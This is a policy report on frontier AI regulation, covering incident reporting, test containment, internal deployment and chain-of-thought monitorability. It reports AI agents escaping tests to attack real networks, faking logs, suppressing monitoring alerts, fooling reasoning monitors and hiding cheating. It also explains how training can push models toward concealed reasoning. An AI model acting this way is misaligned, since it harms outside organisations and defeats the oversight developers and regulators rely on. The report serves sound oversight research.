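| FRONTIER Act with near-miss and should-have-known rules | Probably, and perhaps sooner | 72 hours after the developer should have known | Regulators must decide what competent monitoring would have revealed |

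The nine days before the victim's call count toward the deadline only under the rules in the last row, and under those rules the developer might already have missed it.

The answers also depend on details that have little to do with how dangerous the event was. If the agent had faked its logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did, SB 53 might apply, but only if the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a firewall had stopped the agent at the edge of the victim's network, the near-miss rule would be the clearest basis for a report. If the developer planned to keep the model for internal research, the EU's rules would probably not apply, but the American rules would be unaffected. If the developer had trained the model with slightly less computation, the model would fall below the threshold for SB 53 and for the FRONTIER Act's duties on frontier models. LawAI notes that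 public data do not confirm whether OpenAI's research model was above the threshold.

California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover events like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is harmed. The proposal would also require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

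LawAI's version seems better than current law, mainly because it relies on events a company can observe, such as an agent entering someone else's network.

### Containment and monitoring of tests

The law encourages the kind of test that went wrong, because the Code requires developers to draw out a model's full abilities, which often means removing safeguards. Removing them is reasonable if something else contains the model, but the Code's sandbox requirement is meant to stop a model from stealing its own weights. A developer could meet that requirement and still let an agent attack another company, as Anthropic's models did without trying to copy themselves anywhere.

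One objection to regulating tests is that companies might run fewer of them or choose easier ones. This would be a serious problem, since developers learn what their models can do by testing them. Containment rules would avoid much of this problem because they would penalise a company for isolating a test badly, whatever the test revealed. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses already work under similar rules, so the Commission's comparison fits well on this point.

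Some safeguards interfere with the measurement. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. A company testing the limits of what a model can do has good reason to leave out such safeguards, but much less reason to turn off a monitor that only reads the agent's activity and alerts staff.

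Yet OpenAI had not applied its chain-of-thought monitors to these tests, although it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI found that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company tested the system on an incident it had already studied. The finding is still fairly good evidence that OpenAI could have acted sooner with modest effort. The company now requires this monitoring for tests and training in which models as capable as Sol use tools.

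Anthropic's results are less encouraging for monitors that read a model's reasoning. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a set of monitors that review chains of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. Anthropic considers this incident the most worrying of those it has studied in depth. A regulator should therefore not accept chain-of-thought monitoring as sufficient by itself. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have exposed the fault behind all four incidents, regardless of the model's reasoning.

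Someone must also have the authority to act on a monitor's alerts. On 27 June, OpenAI's alert worked and responders correctly identified its source, but the test continued. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A regulator can check compliance with a rule like this more easily than it can check a monitor's accuracy, because the records would show when the alert arrived and when the test stopped.

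Developers should also have to keep the records of their tests. Anthropic discovered a January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. Without them, at least two of the organisations its models had entered might never have found out.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an outsider helps run the test. Irregular built the environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and a British government test of Mythos 5 in July also led to attacks on a real software project. The AI Act places its duties for models on the developer, who may not control the evaluator's network. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Legislators who want more outside testing could turn such requirements into general rules, and state whether the developer or the evaluator must verify, before a test starts, that it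 is isolated.

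## Models used only inside the company that built them

OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The model escaped during a test, but developers also give unreleased models everyday work, such as writing software and running experiments. Most frontier AI rules draw on product safety law, which takes effect when a company puts something on sale. A model that stays inside the company can therefore do important work for a long time while regulators know little about it.

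### Why internal use matters for control

Employees often work with less restricted models than customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with research. Internal agents may also have permissions that no customer's agent would get, such as permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Some employees can rewrite an agent's instructions, so a malicious or careless employee could make it do harm.

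These permissions are more dangerous together. An agent that can edit code and start training runs could, in principle, weaken the monitor that watches it or influence the training of its successor. Kwon and Casper argue that no single check, such as an output filter or a periodic audit, can capture the risk from a system that changes other systems it depends on. Their argument is mostly theoretical, but OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts.

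Developers have strong commercial reasons to use AI internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. OpenAI's Sam Altman set a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Internal models also tend to be more capable than public ones. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites a METR estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead on average.

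When a public product goes wrong, users complain, researchers investigate and journalists write about it. Internal models produce no such signals. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies must submit trial plans to the regulator before testing a drug on people.

### Three gaps in four sets of rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed Risk Evaluation Act. They analysed the legal texts as of January 2026, when companies had little experience of complying with them. They found the same three gaps in all four: it is unclear which internal uses count, the rules assess models at set times although internal models change continually, and developers hold almost all the information.

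| Rules | Does internal use count? | What if the model changes? | What can officials see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, if a company puts a system into service for its own use | The developer must reassess after a material change, but judges what is material | The developer's framework and serious incidents; full model reports only for models on the market |
| SB 53 | Yes, but the law does not define "extensively" | Regular summaries and a yearly review of the framework | Confidential summaries, incident reports and some whistleblower reports |
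| RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term and only for models linked to New York | As in California | Confidential summaries, faster incident reports and a register of developers |
| Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Developers must take part in testing, but the ban on release cannot affect a model that stays inside | Annual updates to Congress | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

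California and New York both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public transparency reports they require cover only released models. Separate clauses cover internal use. For example, a large developer's framework must describe how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law specifies whether "extensively" refers to the number of employees, the volume of work or how much the company relies on the results. A company might argue that 20 engineers trying out a coding agent is not extensive use, even if the agent can change all of the company's software.

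The second gap exists because an internal model has no release dates to serve as checkpoints. Its developer can fine-tune it every week, connect it to other models or split it into several variants. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring a new assessment when the developer has reason to believe that changes, such as access to additional tools, have "materially undermined" the old one. But a developer may judge each of many small changes immaterial, even if together they make the model much more dangerous.

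The third gap is partly circular, because officials need to know that a company has a model covered by the law before they can demand information about it, and often only the company knows this. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a company could run a powerful internal model for years without the Department of Energy knowing to ask for it. The problem is probably smaller for the best-known developers, since OpenAI and Google are known to have unreleased models, but officials still would not know how many there are, what they can do or what permissions they have.

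### The confidential summaries

California tries to fill the information gap with SB 53, which requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, every three months, "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). Kwon and Casper describe the summaries as quarterly, but a developer may set "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing, and the law does not expressly let the office refuse that schedule.

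Developers do not have to include test results, methods or incident logs in the summaries, or list their internal models, each model's permissions or the safeguards they have removed. Because SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment, a developer that has made no new assessment arguably has nothing new to summarise. The law requires the developer to describe how it assesses internal risks, but does not set how often it must assess them.

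Officials have no independent way to check what they receive. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter outright lies. It is less useful against a short summary that is accurate but uninformative.

An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal use. Legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to the California Assembly analysis. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public records act does not apply to them, according to Counsel Stack's text of the reporting section. The office's annual report covers critical safety incidents but not the summaries, so the legislature may not learn even in general terms what they contain. The clause that allows the office to pass incident reports to other agencies does not mention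 the summaries.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a description of the weak points in a company's monitoring could help an attacker. But that is not a reason for the state to withhold how many developers sent summaries, or how many reported a serious weakness.

### New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Kwon and Casper published their study before Governor Hochul signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, but their description matches the amended provisions on internal use, so their main findings still hold. New York's office will have more control than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the office to agree to any schedule for submitting summaries other than every three months. It also lets the office share the summaries with other government bodies and directs it to consider sending them to the attorney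 general.

The office could probably use its rulemaking power to define "extensively". The Act also lets it consider additional reporting requirements, so it might require each summary to list new permissions. A developer that fails to send a required summary could be liable for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois will also require that regular summaries go to its emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that developers' frameworks must provide for a review of risks before "significant internal use", a phrase about as vague as "extensively".

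The FRONTIER Act would close more of the gaps, although its July text has gaps of its own. The U.S. House of Representatives version would require a framework to cover the decision "whether to internally utilize" a model, and it omits the word "extensively". Large developers would have to provide summaries every three months unless the Under Secretary agreed otherwise. The independent verification organisation (IVO) could also inspect the evidence behind the largest developers' summaries.

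However, the bill's list of framework topics omits the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, which California and New York include. The Under Secretary could add it through the minimum requirements for frameworks. The bill also defines a "substantial modification" of a model as a significant change in how the developer deploys it, and "deploy" means giving it to third parties, so a change to a purely internal model does not seem to qualify. The bill's transparency and verification rules penalise false statements in public transparency reports, registration statements and the largest developers' responses to IVO assessments, but not in the confidential summaries. The government might have to rely on other laws if a developer lied in one of those summaries.

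### Whether the EU AI Act covers a company's own use

The EU AI Act does not clearly state whether it applies to internal use. In work first released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, Pistillo concludes that the Act could apply to most internal use but calls this an open question. Kwon and Casper reach a similar conclusion, but they rely heavily on the December 2025 version, so their agreement adds little independent support.

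The argument is strongest for AI systems. The Act applies to companies that put a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its coding agent to staff in a Paris office seems to do this. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. An American developer might therefore come under the Act if its European staff used research results from an agent that ran only in the United States.

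For an internal coding agent, this would achieve little by itself, because the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to models rather than systems. The Act covers a model only when its developer places it on the market.

Pistillo considers two ways to include internal models. One is to interpret "placing on the market" broadly enough to cover a company's use of a model in its own business. The European Commission's guidelines support this reading by listing a model used for "internal processes" as an example. But Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the phrase's natural meaning, and it would erase most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

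He finds an argument based on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, more persuasive. Under this recital, once a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Internal agents nearly always involve building a model into a system, because a model needs software and tools around it to do useful work.

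The main objection comes from the same recital, which exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as this does not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption only in a footnote, but it deserves more weight because the Commission cannot easily rely on one sentence of the recital and disregard another.

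The scope of the exemption depends on how "essential" is interpreted. A model that summarises staff meetings probably qualifies, but one that helps train the company's next commercial model probably does not. The company could argue that its engineers would manage without the model, though this argument becomes less convincing as AI does more of the work.

The Act also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for "scientific research and development". Pistillo interprets this narrowly, because the preamble treats product-oriented research separately. He compares the Act with the EU's chemicals regulation, which describes scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption might cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it, but not an agent that improves the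 efficiency of commercial training runs.

The analogy is imperfect because some pure science happens on an enormous scale, as at the CERN particle physics laboratory, and basic research may later improve a product. Another exemption covers research and testing before a company puts a model into service. On Pistillo's reading, this exemption would end once employees start using the model for real work.

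There is a fairly good case that the Act covers an agent that European staff use to build commercial models. The case is much weaker if the developer keeps the agent away from its European offices, because it is unclear what counts as use "in the Union". If the argument from recital 97 succeeds, internal use would count as placing the model on the market, and the developer would arguably owe the Commission a full model report when staff begin to use it. This may change one of the findings of Kwon and Casper, who assume that the Commission would receive only a general framework for internal models, because full reports are due when a model reaches the market.

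### A model that changes every week

Suppose a developer uses a model only internally, as a coding agent. The developer assesses the model on 1 January, sends the states a summary of the result the same day, and plans to send the next summary on 1 April. Every week it fine-tunes the model on the company's own code. On 12 February it lets the agent start training runs without approval, and on 5 March it lets the agent edit the monitoring software's settings.

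In staged tests, the January version of the model gets past the company's monitor in 2% of attempts. Each weekly update raises this rate by a tenth. The company's framework requires a new assessment only if an update raises the rate by at least 25% over the previous version, so no update triggers one. After 12 updates, the rate is 2% × 1.1^12, or about 6.3%, more than three times the January rate.

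The table assumes that the state laws are in force, that the FRONTIER Act has passed in its July form, that the developer is large enough to need an IVO, and that the IVO also reported on 1 January.

| Rule | What officials would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code, if they cover the model | A new risk assessment, if the developer considers the changes material | No fixed date; the new permission on 12 February is the likeliest trigger |
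| EU AI Act and Code, if they do not | Nothing about this model | At release, if ever |
| SB 53 | A summary, which may repeat the January assessment | 1 April, or later if the developer sets another schedule |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, unless the office's rules require more | 1 April, or later if the office agrees |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A summary; from 2028, also whether the company followed its framework | On the summary schedule; yearly for the audit |
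| Risk Evaluation Act | Whatever the Department of Energy requests | Only after a request |
| FRONTIER Act, summary | A summary of an internal-use assessment | 1 April, or later if the Under Secretary agrees |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | An outside judgement of the safeguards | By 1 July, or within seven days of the IVO finding that its January conclusion no longer holds |

Under the state laws, the agent could run with access to its own monitoring settings for nearly four weeks before the next summary, which might not mention the change. The IVO could discover it sooner, but the bill only requires the developer to give access on request, so the IVO would have to ask at the right time. If the agent used its new access to deceive the company, the developer could also file an incident report before the summary, but only if it noticed the deception and decided that the event qualified.

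The framework would work better if the company compared each version with the last one it had assessed. The third update would then trigger a new assessment on 22 January, because three 10% increases compound to about 33%. This would require more testing, since reliably telling a 2% rate from a 2.7% rate takes roughly 8,000 staged attempts on each version. A rule based on permissions would need no tests to trigger a reassessment, because the company knows when it lets an agent edit its monitoring settings. A law could require the company to reassess the model before granting such access.

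### Remedies and their costs

Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without recommending one. To make its scope clearer, a law could define the systems it covers by what they do, such as whether the company relies on their work or gives them access to sensitive infrastructure. This would target the risk well, but officials would depend on the company's own description. They could more easily verify a limit on the total computation a model uses while running, but computation is a poor measure of risk, because an internal transcription service might use far more of it than an agent with access to the company's model weights.

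Laws could also require a new assessment when a model shows a dangerous ability, starts a new kind of high-stakes work or causes a pattern of incidents. The drawbacks are more complicated rules, criteria that go out of date and a temptation for companies to train their models to pass the tests.

Continuous oversight is a more demanding option. Companies would keep records of changes, evaluations and incidents that auditors could examine and regulators could inspect periodically. This would burden companies more, and governments would need staff who could understand the records. Record-keeping seems the best place to start, because companies already need good records to investigate their own incidents.

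Regulators could also ask for the data and methods behind each confidential summary. They would need secure storage and expert staff to handle trade secrets, but bank, nuclear and drug regulators already manage this. Competitive pressure is harder to remove, because strong security slows a company down and the first company to automate its research may gain a lasting advantage.

None of these remedies works well without penalties for companies that ignore them. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing models until the company's internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent that use. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would go further in one respect, because they could restrict internal use directly.

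Officials still have to discover a violation before they can punish it, and for an internal model an employee may be the only reliable source. Illinois does the most for such employees. It gives them access to a state hotline and requires companies to summarise employees' reports for officers and directors every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, so the law does not protect a contractor who maintains a company's internal monitors.

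## Proposals to keep models' reasoning readable to monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both use software that checks their models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. These monitors are useful only while the models write their reasoning in words that a person or another program can follow. In July 2025, researchers from several competing laboratories warned that models' reasoning might not stay readable, and policy researchers have since proposed ways for companies and governments to keep it so. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to report when a model's chain of thought becomes less legible, but they are not required to keep it legible.

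### Why models reason in words

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Britain's AISI, gave the warning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Their explanation starts with the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers and produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Information moves only up the stack, so the model can send it from the top back to the lower layers only by writing a token and reading it again.

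If a model can manage five steps of planning internally and an act of sabotage takes fifty, it has to write out much of the plan in its chain of thought, much as people use paper for long multiplication. The chain of thought is usually in ordinary language because models first learn from human writing.

A model's written reasoning can show why it did something. For example, a model that deliberately fails a safety test gives the same wrong answers as one that lacks the ability, but its reasoning may reveal the difference. Models that cheat on tasks have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" beforehand.

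Models also write out reasoning that they could do internally. This helps monitors, but Korbak and colleagues consider it a weaker basis for safety because future models may stop doing it. A harmful act that takes little planning may leave no trace in the text.

### How training and design can hide the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. If they also reward or penalise the reasoning itself, they can teach a model to hide cheating. Suppose a coding model earns one point for passing a test and loses one point whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. Honest work succeeds 60% of the time and so earns 0.6 points on average. Cheating openly earns nothing, but cheating without writing down the plan earns a full point, so training will favour hidden cheating.

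Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding polite answers may make the reasoning more polite too. A penalty for long reasoning encourages a model to leave out steps.

Developers can train on a model's reasoning text by accident. For example, OpenAI discovered that it had graded some models' chains of thought during training, and concluded that the effect was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found OpenAI's evidence fairly reassuring, and the reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Because a company could break a promise not to train on reasoning text without realising it, such a promise needs some form of checking.

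A new architecture could cause a more fundamental change by letting a model feed its internal numbers back through its own layers and continue reasoning there instead of writing a token. A network with 100 layers that runs through them four times before each token can take up to about 400 steps in a row without writing anything. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses such a design, called recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

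### Measurements from December 2025 to November 2026

Early measurements were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in which, for example, a second model tries to work out whether a hint influenced the first model's answer or whether the first model cheated on a coding task. Most frontier models were fairly monitorable, and monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Reinforcement learning did not seem to reduce monitorability much at the scale OpenAI was then using. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them.

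OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The monitorability score combines the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

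Most of Astra's decline came from shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence a monitor needs. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse. Astra could also do far more without writing any reasoning. Tests by Britain's AISI suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would need to do them.

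OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can do this has more of the skill it would need to hide a harmful plan, though it will not necessarily hide one. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

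The company is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the increase in control, but that statement does not cover Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes improve this ability. Lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction after initial training, also improves it. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

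The finding about perplexity complicates regulation, because better text prediction is one of the main aims of AI development. Readable reasoning could decline even if a government banned recurrent designs. In the December post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of this relationship and asks all frontier developers to publish their own figures.

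Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning remained legible. Anthropic reported a slight increase in Mythos 5.1's control over its chain of thought.

### The monitorability tax

Developers may have to accept extra computing, slower answers or lower capability to keep a model's reasoning readable. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) calls the total burden on the developer the "monitorability tax". OpenAI uses the term more narrowly for what a developer gives up by choosing a smaller model that reasons at length over a larger one that writes less. Its 2025 experiments suggested that this choice could greatly improve monitorability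 with a small loss of capability.

The tax creates a problem when companies compete. Suppose developers A and B each earn $10 billion a year while both keep their models' reasoning readable. Switching to an opaque design saves a developer the $1 billion tax in computing. If only one switches, it also takes $2 billion of profit from the other by offering a cheaper service. But each opaque model costs both companies $2 billion in expected losses, because undetected incidents would reduce customers' trust in AI generally.

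| Annual profit | B keeps reasoning readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps reasoning readable | A: $10 billion; B: $10 billion | A: $6 billion; B: $11 billion |
| A switches | A: $11 billion; B: $6 billion | A: $7 billion; B: $7 billion |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 billion more by switching, and the same is true for B. If both switch, each earns $7 billion, instead of the $10 billion each would have earned if neither had.

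### Voluntary agreements, domestic rules and treaties

Delaney and colleagues consider three solutions to this problem: a voluntary agreement between companies, domestic policy and an international agreement. Which one is needed depends on how large the tax is compared with the benefit to society. The two-developer example shows why if we assume that each opaque model also causes $5 billion a year in expected harm to the public.

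With a tax below $4 billion, both companies earn more if neither switches than if both do, so they have a reason to make a voluntary agreement. Each could still gain the amount of the tax by cheating. At $1 billion, the risk to their reputations might be enough to prevent cheating. At $3 billion, cheating is more tempting and the agreement is worth only $1 billion a year to each company, so the agreement would probably need outside inspection.

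If the savings are between $4 billion and $9 billion, the companies do better when both switch, so they have no financial reason to agree not to. The public still loses more than the companies gain, which is the argument for a domestic rule. A government could require readable reasoning in all sufficiently advanced models, or buy only models that meet a standard. Above $9 billion, the savings exceed the total harm in this example, so a rule would cost more than it is worth.

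A domestic rule does not bind foreign developers. If the tax is $6 billion, a foreign company that uses an opaque design can undercut both A and B, and the public is still exposed to its model's risks. An international agreement becomes necessary when the tax is high enough to move customers or research abroad. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki, a co-author of the 2025 warning, has cautioned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for international coordination on AI safeguards.

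Nobody knows how much efficiency AI models would lose by keeping their reasoning readable. One of the policy report's authors informally asked technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient opaque reasoning would be by the time AI matches people at most work. The median guess was tenfold, but the guesses varied enormously. The same author suspects that opaque designs will prevail if the advantage is more than about threefold. These are only guesses, but they suggest that a voluntary agreement to keep reasoning readable may not last.

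Research could also reduce what developers give up to keep models monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The method puts training pressure on the chain of thought, but it does not use a monitor's verdict as the reward, so it avoids the most obvious incentive to hide misbehaviour.

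However large the tax turns out to be, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results, governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and researchers look for ways to monitor designs that do not reason in words. Verification seems the most urgent step for governments, because all three kinds of agreement depend on it.

### Disclosure indicators and the audit of three developers

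Disclosure is less demanding because it lets developers choose their designs but makes them report the consequences. The first version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Guest, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026, proposed that developers report four indicators and give qualified outsiders access to raw chains of thought. The November update by Davies and Bearman counts this access as a fifth indicator. It also adds details of the model's architecture to the proposed disclosures, because a model may still write a chain of thought that it no longer needs.

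| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Disclosure by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
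| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone | Full |

Checking whether a model's reasoning is faithful takes several tests because reasoning can mislead in different ways. Testers can plant a hint and check whether the reasoning discloses that the model used it. To see whether the model relied on its reasoning, they can alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If performance falls, the original wording may have carried hidden information.

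Uplift is easy to misread without the detection rates. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of a model's harmful behaviour from actions alone and 85% when it also reads the chain of thought, an uplift of 25 points. For the next model, the rates are 70% and 75%. Uplift has fallen to five points, partly because the actions reveal more, but detection with the chain of thought has also fallen by ten points. Astra's results followed a similar pattern.

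The July audit found that no developer reported every indicator, but each indicator was reported by at least one developer. It concludes that reporting the full set is feasible. The November results only partly support this, because four of the five indicators had still not been fully disclosed by any developer. The three companies also use different tests, so it is hard to tell whose models are most monitorable. Davies and Bearman want embedded evaluators or an IVO, as in the FRONTIER Act, to repeat the audit with deeper access.

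There is some precedent for that access. METR, for example, has examined raw chains of thought from companies' internal models under agreed terms.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report their models' "opaque serial depth", the longest computation a model can perform without a readable intermediate step. Looping a network four times would roughly quadruple this figure. Outsiders could verify the reported figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the full design. The proposal covers unreleased prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, so regulators could learn of a change before the company had built a product around it.

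### The industry's own norms

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends norms under which developers would publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long problems, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature.

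These norms address the causes of the problem more directly than the disclosure indicators do. However, the two norms on training and architecture apply only "all else equal". In the two-developer example, an opaque design saves $1 billion, so a company could switch to it and still claim to follow the norm. The brief also states that other considerations may override its recommendations, and it does not say how large a saving would justify an opaque design.

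The Forum does not recommend showing raw chains of thought to the public, because companies might then train models to write presentable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues raise the same concern but make no recommendation either way. Davies and Bearman propose giving access only to qualified outsiders, which avoids most of this problem.

### How a rule could go wrong

A rule that holds for a few years and then collapses could be worse than none. The policy report author who ran the informal survey worries that companies would then apply enormous computing power to newly permitted designs, causing a sudden and dangerous jump in capability. Without a rule, the same change might come gradually, leaving time to learn from smaller failures. The author is undecided but leans towards preserving readable reasoning, because even a few more years of it would help researchers study AI systems and use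 them for safety work. A government could reduce the danger by planning how to relax the rule in stages.

A rule could also lock developers into a design that later turns out to be worse than the alternatives. Korbak and colleagues think that training a model's reasoning directly might improve its behaviour enough to justify some loss of monitorability. Other methods, such as reading a model's internal activations, might one day work better than reading its text. Korbak said in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that most policy interventions in this area involve complex trade-offs. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind offer a more flexible approach. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, developers could move away from written reasoning if they showed that their models remained as easy to monitor.

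The most serious risk is that a rule rewards reasoning that looks readable but misleads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a model's written rationale is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. If a regulator fined companies for low legibility scores, companies could train models to write clear, reassuring text, and that kind of training can hide misbehaviour. Penalties would be safer if they depended on whether monitors catch harmful behaviour when testers help a model evade them. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests open partly to make gaming harder, but this also lets a company choose the tests its model does best on. Independent testers should therefore choose at least some of the tests.

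Disclosure avoids many of these problems but may change little. OpenAI reported Astra's decline and released the model despite criticism from researchers and a US senator. It cited alignment tests in which Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. Those results are relevant, but OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what the tests can show.

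OpenAI has promised not to accept further declines "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it did not say what the limit is. A modest law would require each developer to publish such a limit in its frontier AI framework before training a model. SB 53 already binds large developers to their frameworks, so California could enforce the limit without prescribing an architecture.

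## Britain, China and South Korea, and the pledges to keep AI under human control

Britain has no AI statute, but it has a government body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which provided some of the evidence about Astra's hidden reasoning. China has several binding AI rules, mostly about what services open to the public produce, and discusses loss of control mainly in guidance. South Korea has put safety duties for the most powerful models into law but has postponed fines. In November 2026, British, American and Chinese leaders all endorsed human control of AI without settling what it would require.

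### AISI and its access to models

Britain founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government explained that it did so because people could build powerful systems faster than they could make them safe. The institute is part of the government's science department and is not a regulator. It says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years.

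Like CAISI, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. It also tests whether models can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. Its research on control includes how people could oversee what it calls a "somewhat misaligned" model.

Developers give the institute access voluntarily, as no British law obliges them to submit a model, hand over its chains of thought or wait for the results. The institute often tests models with safeguards disabled, and developers may cooperate more readily because it can't block a release. But if a company refused access, the institute could do little except say so publicly.

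The AI Security Institute's independence is already useful. OpenAI had reported reassuring results on how well GPT-6 Astra respected security restrictions. On 28 September, the institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results may be right, since the tests differ, but an official who had only OpenAI's results would not have known about the simulated attacks.

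### The Zero Energy cyber range

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network, called Zero Energy, had passed a security design review and had no planted way in, so a model had to find a route that the designers did not know about.

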